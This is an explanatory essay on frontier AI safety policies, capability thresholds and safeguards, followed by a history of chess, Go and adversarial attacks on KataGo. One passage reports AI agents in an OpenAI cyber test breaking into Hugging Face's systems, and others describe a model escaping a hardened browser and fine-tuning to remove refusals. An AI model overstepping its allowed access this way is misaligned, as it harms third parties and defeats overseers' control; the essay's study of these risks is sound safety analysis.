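# Dangerous capability thresholds and the record of tasks once thought to need general intelligence

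## How capability thresholds trigger safeguards

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. METR, a research group that tests these models, first proposed such policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

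These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Developers often describe a threshold by something a model could do, or could help a person do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system or guiding a novice to a biological weapon. They give a model tasks to find out whether it has reached the threshold. The result depends heavily on the choice of task, and people have a poor record of judging what abilities a task requires. Many thought that master-level chess required general intelligence until a program that could do little besides play chess beat the world champion.

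### Threat model, threshold, test, decision, safeguard

The basic rule is that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer must have certain protections in place. Five steps lead from a worry about harm to a working safeguard.

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm with an AI system, and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the route to such harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can find or build tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

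Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from threat models. It traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The company calls the result a Critical Capability Level.

The next step is to test the model. The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which makes models easy to compare. A raw score can understate a model's ability, so testers also work on elicitation, which means improving the prompts, supplying tools, or letting the model try many times and keeping the best attempt. They may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous questions during the test. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some of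 its tests in the first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in writing before it answers, though the company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Other tests measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system than with other tools. In a typical trial, two groups of volunteers attempt the same task, one with the model and the other with only the internet, and researchers compare their results.

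People, rather than test scores alone, decide when to trigger safeguards. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, staff, and outside experts as needed, judge how close it is to the critical level. If they find it is still distant, they may move the alert threshold.

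There are two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, such as by training it to refuse, running separate programs (classifiers) that screen conversations, and reserving some abilities for vetted users. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the refusals. Of OpenAI's two levels, "High" requires full safeguards against misuse before a model is released, and "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

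In the summer of 2026 OpenAI went through this whole sequence with a model called Astra. Staff concluded from early test results and expert opinion that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability, as the company disclosed on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then began monitoring every run in which Astra had access to tools, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra's training data had included those flaws, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working through it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened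 browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, having planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. For a Critical model, OpenAI's written rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reports only a partial halt, in which it delayed a large training run until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

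Anthropic has loosened the "then" half of the rule more openly. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Google DeepMind may similarly consider, when judging whether a release is acceptable, whether another company's public model already offers the same capability with weaker protections.

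### The wording of the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework that contains them. The table sets out the thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks. A "zero-day" is a flaw that a software maker does not yet know about, an "exploit" is a means of using a flaw to attack, and "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

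| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic relevant background, so that they can create known threats | CBRN uplift level 1: the model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in reference scenarios, adding expected harm "at severe scale". A lower, tracked level covers significant harm short of severe |
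| Novel biological and chemical weapons | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds such weapons back, so that a well-funded team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the full making of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" | No separate level |
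| Cyber attacks | No threshold | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: it builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Cyber uplift level 1: the model gives enough uplift "with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |

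OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe things a tester can watch a model do or fail to do, such as building an exploit. Google DeepMind's describe consequences, so a model reaches its cyber level only if it adds to the expected harm in the world. Nobody can observe expected harm in a test, so testers still have to pick tasks and argue from the results to the harm. Any mistake about what a task shows then affects that argument instead of the threshold itself. Anthropic's weapons thresholds lie somewhere between, since they describe help with an outcome that no responsible tester would let happen.

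The developers also measure a model's help against different baselines. For novices, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous, because help that people could already get from older models no longer counts.

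### From company policy to legal duty

Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. From 1 January 2027, the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes a way to meet them that includes a written safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to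 show how its practices line up with the Californian law and the European code, and Anthropic also handles legal compliance outside its main policy. The laws largely leave each company to define its own capability thresholds, so a company can meet the duty to publish a threshold even if it has chosen a bad one.

### How a task relates to the danger

A threshold task is a task, or a test of it, whose completion is used to decide that a model has reached a threshold. Some threshold tasks are harm tasks, meaning that doing them is itself a step in causing the harm. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, as an attacker would on a victim's machine. The testers therefore had to infer little about whether Astra could carry out that step, though a real attack also requires a target, a motive and a way past any defenders.

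For biological weapons, developers use stand-in tests, such as written questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed, because they cannot give a novice a model and wait to see whether the novice produces a pathogen. Inferring danger from these tests takes more steps than inferring it from a direct test. OpenAI adds another step by giving priority to biological tests and using the results as evidence about chemical weapons too.

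An indicator task matters mainly as a sign of some wider ability. Fixing a bug in the code that trains a model is harmless in itself, but a model that can do this and the rest of a researcher's job might speed up AI development so much that every other threat arrives sooner. This is one reason all three developers also have thresholds for automated AI research.

A threshold for any type of task can fail in two directions. One is a false alarm, in which a model passes the threshold but the danger it was meant to mark is absent. Anthropic's 2023 policy could have caused one, because it called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint for further study after concluding that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need the stronger safeguards. False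 alarms matter because safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users, including people defending computer systems.

A missed danger is one that is present even though the model has not passed the threshold. In a small-scale example from 2026, AI agents taking a cyber test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The agents did this even though OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, but the damage fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools.

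Narrow competence, meaning skill at a task without the wider abilities a person with that skill would have, can cause tests to overstate or understate a model's danger. A model might answer laboratory questions as well as a virologist but be little use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. Another might be very bad at running a research project but very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic ran into the general problem early, and in 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because, it said, they could miss emerging risks or be too cautious for the real level of concern. It instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, a first step towards what engineers call a safety case.

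Such arguments still depend on test results, and developers draw conclusions when a model fails a test as well as when it passes. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk to develop and release, because it should lack the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. That reasoning is sound only if the tests detect those capabilities. If a model does reach a level, the stronger safeguards, which also burden legitimate users, are justified only if the tests measure the danger. We therefore need to know, for any threshold task, whether passing it shows danger and whether failing it shows safety.

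## What it means to say a task requires general intelligence

The natural way to answer both questions is to ask what abilities a task demands. If no person could fix a failed virology experiment without understanding virology, it seems to follow that a model which passes a test on failed experiments understands virology too. The boldest judgement of this kind is that a task requires general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to handle a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. The phrase runs together three claims:

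- The necessity claim: only a general system could do the task.
- The first-system claim: the first system to do the task will in fact be general, whether or not it had to be.
- The bundle claim: any system that does the task will also be able to do certain other things.

If the necessity claim is true, the first system to do the task has to be general, so it will also have a general system's other abilities. Neither of the weaker claims implies this, because either can be true of a task that a narrow system could do.

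Calculating machines refute the necessity claim for long multiplication, though for most of history only people could do it, and someone might easily have concluded that it takes a mind. They also refute the first-system claim, since the first machines to multiply did little else. But a modest bundle claim is still true, because anything that multiplies correctly can also work out wages, floor areas and currency conversions, which are all multiplication.

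A chess engine has a smaller set of abilities than a human player. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, pointed out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

With language models, the first-system claim can be true while the necessity claim is false. Suppose that a large language model is the first system to write good replies to customers' complaints, and that it can also translate, write code and explain tax law. A year later, an engineer trains a much smaller model on nothing but complaints and replies, and it does the job just as well but can't do anything else. The task never needed a general system, and a system can be good at it without being able to explain tax law. Whether the first-system claim is true depends on what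 people are building as well as on the task. When companies put most of their money into general-purpose models, one of those models may well be the first to do something that a special-purpose system could also have done.

Safety policies can rest on any of these claims. A developer that treats an indicator task as a sign of wider ability relies on the bundle claim and gets a false alarm if that claim is false. A developer that feels safe because its models are plainly not general is applying the necessity claim to the harm itself, and will miss the danger if a narrow system can cause that harm.

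### AI-complete problems

Computer scientists call tasks that supposedly need general intelligence "AI-complete". According to Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies it to any problem whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", which means building human-level intelligence. Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a person does. The 1991 version remarked that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" these problems seemed to require, and the 2003 version repeats the remark with the year changed.

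The word borrows from NP-completeness, a precise idea in the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP. Researchers have used reductions, which are recipes for turning one problem into another, to show that thousands of problems from physics, biology and industry are NP-complete.

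Nobody knows how to turn a program for recognising faces into one for translating Finnish. For most of the tasks that people call AI-complete, the label is an opinion about difficulty. A 2003 definition that Yampolskiy reviews even includes opinion as a criterion, counting an AI problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that finding one would be hard.

Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing reductions. He imagined a "human oracle", a function that can compute anything any human mind can. He called a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve converts into it quickly. In the Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. The test is AI-complete by this definition because the judge may ask anything, so any problem can become a question. Chess isn't AI-complete, because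 a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode all those other problems.

Even if we accept this proof, it applies to a test that allows any question and therefore contains every other task by construction. Yampolskiy notes that answering questions becomes far easier if each one must stand alone, and that IBM's Watson had already done remarkably well at this against champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He also quotes a 1992 encyclopedia article that calls vision AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". A real threshold task is a limited set of problems in a fixed format, so passing it wouldn't guarantee general intelligence, even if passing a test of unrestricted conversation would.

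### Competing definitions of generality

People usually call a system narrow if it performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, however well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move if someone held a board in front of its camera, and that the strongest chess program could not find its way to city hall. "General" is harder to define, and researchers have tried several approaches.

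Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. The total, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's "universal intelligence",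 in effect a weighted average of its success across all the environments in $E$.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but the measure gives little weight to environments as complex as chess, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to after each observation, and picks the best action nine times out of ten.

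The weights come from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects these weights. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a usable test. The weights are also awkward for safety purposes, because a hospital's computer network takes far more bits to describe than chess and so counts for far less. A model could become expert at attacking such a network while its score barely changed.

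The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. It depends on how much skill a system gains, and over how wide a scope of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the argument that a developer can produce skill at a benchmark with enough training data, and that this skill does not imply a general ability to reason. If two systems played chess equally well, but one had needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

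*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, worth 10% each, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A total hides gaps like this, so the paper recommends publishing all ten scores. It also warns of "capability contortions", in which a strength masks a weakness. For instance, a model that can hold an entire codebase in its working memory may appear to remember the project from last week.

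*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this approach highly for building on a century of human testing, but objects that it doesn't settle whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when prompted. The profile also deliberately leaves out specialist know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure as separate types that could arrive before or after AGI. So a developer that waited for a score of 100% before worrying about either could act much too late.

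Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale will work. They argue that if one reasonable weighting of tasks gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible weighting will give a very different score. They treat generality as a matter of degree, always relative to the goals and environments someone cares about. That seems right, and it means that "this task requires general intelligence" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the range of abilities.

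### Why one skill suggests others

People are used to judging other people, whose abilities tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. According to Krakauer's review, later researchers have found the same pattern across many populations and cultures. A single factor, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores and strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance. An employer who learns that an applicant is very good at mathematics therefore has some reason to expect her to pick up accounting quickly. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a single mental capacity or a by-product of tests that draw on overlapping processes.

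Whatever the cause, this is a fact about human brains, which share a basic design. An engineer can build a system with one ability and not the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that the models have the other abilities we would expect in a person with the same score.

Even so, language models' scores on different tests do correlate, often more strongly than people's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. These results are evidence for a bundle claim about language models. They can't support the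 necessity claim, because the samples contain only language models and so leave out narrow systems such as calculators, which can multiply perfectly but would fail most of these tests.

Krakauer also suggests mundane reasons for the pattern. The models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. The correlation may also be weakening. On a set of four tests, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after developers began to specialise in reasoning models in September 2024. The second figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence. But a developer who infers a model's skill in biology from its mathematics score is relying on a correlation that could change with training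 methods.

### The AI effect

People tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". John McCarthy, a founder of the field, reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Togelius (2020), in *A very short history of some times we solved AI*, made the point with a series of mock announcements. The earliest is from 1956, when a program called Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Its reasoning is that surely nobody could have such mathematical ability without being highly intelligent. Similar announcements follow for chess, Go and fluent text.

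Some people think the sceptics are moving the goalposts by naming a harder test each time a machine passes the last one. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar complaint about the term AGI. Togelius is more relaxed, because he thinks each success teaches us something about the task, including whether it needed "real" intelligence.

People who stop treating a task as a mark of general intelligence after a machine does it are sometimes correcting a mistake and sometimes unfairly changing the standard. We can often tell which by testing the system on other tasks. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who then dropped chess as a mark of general intelligence was correcting a mistake. If a system can do the task and many others, a sceptic who drops the task merely because a machine has done it is unfairly changing the standard.

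Togelius used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of a system that can write superficially coherent text without being generally intelligent. This example is less clear-cut than Deep Blue. He was probably right about GPT-3, but its successors, GPT-4 and GPT-5, had much broader abilities. Fluent text therefore turned out to be an early sign of breadth, unlike Deep Blue's chess.

Developers face the same ambiguity when they revise a threshold, as Anthropic did with self-copying in 2024. To judge whether the developer learned something or merely changed its standard, outsiders need evidence of what else models that can copy themselves can do.

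### A general model trained for one job

Suppose a developer takes a general-purpose model, fine-tunes it to find security flaws, and sells it behind an interface that accepts source code and returns only a list of flaws. Is this system narrow or general?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the product a very low score because the product is useless in almost every environment. The model behind the interface would score higher if it still responds sensibly to other inputs. Chollet would ask how quickly the model could learn a different job, and would give it little credit for finding flaws after training on so much text and code. An examiner would have to remove the interface before applying the ten-ability profile, and might then find that fine-tuning had damaged some abilities but not others.

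The product is narrow, but the model inside it may be general. The product's success would show only that this developer started from a general system, not that finding flaws requires one. Customers get only a list of flaws, but a thief who copies the weights could discard the interface and fine-tune the model again to write exploits. If theft or open release is realistic, the developer should apply its thresholds to the weights and to what someone could make of them with a little more training.

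## Predictions refuted by special-purpose programs: chess, Go and translation

Deep Blue contained no general model, so its success is clear evidence against the claim that only a general intelligence could play chess that well. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, is equally clear evidence against the same claim about Go. Translation is a less clear case because today's best translation systems can also do many other things.

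### Chess

Claude Shannon wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that people generally considered skilful chess to require "thinking". A machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by the word. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, went further in 1958, suggesting that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

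The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more definite in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, so no program that good would play only chess. Such programs "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, connects this prediction to the book's main theme, that a reasoner has to be able to step outside a system and think about it from a higher level.

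Shannon had already described a way to play chess that involves no stepping outside. The machine needs a formula for scoring positions, and he offered one as an illustration. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

$$f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p - 0.5w + 0.1m$$

Each letter is White's total minus Black's. The letters from $k$ to $p$ cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, $w$ covers weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated), and $m$ covers legal moves. A king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

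The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just taken a queen appears nine points ahead until the opponent takes one back. The machine therefore looks ahead to Black's replies and picks the move that gives White the best score if Black makes the reply that is worst for White. If $f_{ij}$ is the score after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$, White picks the $i$ that gives $\max_i \min_j f_{ij}$.

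Suppose the two sides have equal pieces, only the pieces matter, and Black can capture only the piece White has just moved.

| White's move | Score if Black recaptures | Score if Black does something else | Worst outcome for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended knight | 3 − 9 = −6 | +3 | −6 |
| Knight takes a defended pawn | 1 − 3 = −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Rook takes an undefended pawn | Black can't | +1 | +1 |

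If the program evaluates only its own move, it takes the knight, for +3, and then loses its queen. Evaluating Black's reply as well leads it to take the undefended pawn instead.

Looking further ahead works the same way, but the tree of moves grows very quickly. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop at some depth and rely on the formula there.

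IBM built Deep Blue to do this kind of search extremely fast. It had a moderate amount of chess knowledge and examined about 200 million positions a second, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Davis was writing in 1996, after an earlier match that Kasparov won, but he already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry, answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". Davis did think Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, though this was not enough to win the 1997 rematch.

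John McCarthy, in *AI as Sport* (1997), treated the enormous amount of computation behind Deep Blue's victory as a measure of how little researchers understood the principles of AI. Hofstadter took a similar view in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He argued that the program tells us nothing about how people play. This is a fair reply to anyone who hoped to learn about the mind from chess programs, but in making it he gives up the claim that chess at that level needs a mind.

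Others had expected a computer chess champion all along, and much sooner. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of a November 1957 address, made four predictions for the next decade. The best known, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), is that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". A computer did become champion, but it took forty years. In an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had also expected machines to handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", but a computer became chess champion without that ability.

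In the intervening years, experts had little idea what to expect from chess computers. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. As late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player.

### Go

After Kasparov's defeat, people who wanted a game that still needed human intelligence turned to Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's match, The New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, who said that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. The article added that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was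 "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

There were good reasons for this. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, so four moves lead to 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The newspaper estimated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a move if it looked as far ahead as chess programs did.

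Even then, the computer would have no good way to score the positions it reached. All the stones are identical, so it can't add up piece values, and a single stone can turn a player's large territory into the opponent's. Strong players look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead". Programmers had tried to write this knowledge down. "You have to make a program play smart like a person," said David Fotland, whose program was one of the strongest of its day. It recognised about 1,100 patterns and used some 200 strategic ideas, but Hut thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program within a few months.

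The chess news site ChessBase disagreed. Its *Forget chess* predicted that brute force would succeed at Go, as it had at chess, well before anyone simulated human intuition.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Neither Fotland nor ChessBase had quite foreseen its method. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that still searched a tree of moves, but used neural networks that learned from examples in place of handwritten knowledge. A "policy network" suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the 200 possible moves. A "value network" estimates who is winning, so the search needn't continue to the end of the game.

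The search adds to its tree a little at a time. On each pass, it starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score, which in the later program AlphaZero is roughly:

$$Q + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the average result so far of passes through this move, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. The policy network supplies $p$, the probability that this is the move to play. $N$ is the number of passes that have continued from the position, $n$ is the number that tried this move, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. When a pass reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value network estimates the result, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move on the path. After hundreds or thousands of passes, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

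Suppose that $c = 1$ and that 100 passes have continued from a position. Move A was tried in 80 of them, with an average result of 0.50, and has a $p$ of 0.6, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Move B was tried in the other 20, with an average result of 0.45, and has a $p$ of 0.3, so it scores about 0.59. The next pass therefore tries B, even though A has the higher average. Move C has a $p$ of 0.001 and hasn't been tried, so it scores 0.01 and the search in effect ignores it. This saves a lot of work, provided that the network is right about C.

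AlphaGo's networks first learned from millions of human moves, then improved through games against copies of the program. A version from October 2017 learned from self-play alone. In this kind of training, the policy network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value network learns to predict who won. Better networks make the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better games to learn from. AlphaZero used the same method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. The method was fairly general, but AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game.

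In a follow-up article that Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut told the journalist who had interviewed him in 1997, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." The journalist also withdrew his own remark about AI becoming as good as the real thing. His retraction is another example of the AI effect, but he had a good reason for it. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him, AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards and couldn't generalise even to similar games with different rules.

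### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

AlphaGo's successors turned out to be narrow even within Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The resulting program beat KataGo in 97% of games, although it plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

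The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

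KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the improved versions. They also tried to build a more resistant version by training an attacker and a defender in turn against each other for nine rounds. The table shows results from both groups. For the later versions, searching about 64 positions per move is enough for superhuman play.

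| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | How often the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on examples of the trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The 91% comes from a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other attacks all use some variant of the ring. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but a version of KataGo that had learned to stop one would still lose to the next. Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, and the ring still beat it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself gets little practice against traps it would never set.

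A strong human player who had never seen the ring could understand the danger from a short explanation. KataGo lacked that ability, and professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years without finding a reason to suspect this. This disproved even a modest bundle claim, that a program that beats champions can also handle positions amateurs find easy.

KataGo can really play Go, and would still easily beat any professional who didn't know the trick. To conclude otherwise from its losses would be a mistake similar to one Edgar Allan Poe made about the Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured in the nineteenth century. Poe argued that a person must be inside because it sometimes lost, whereas a true machine would always win. There was in fact a person inside, but Shannon pointed out that the argument doesn't follow. Like KataGo, an AI system can have an absurd blind spot and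 still be effective, so it can do a lot of damage if its victims don't know where the blind spot is.

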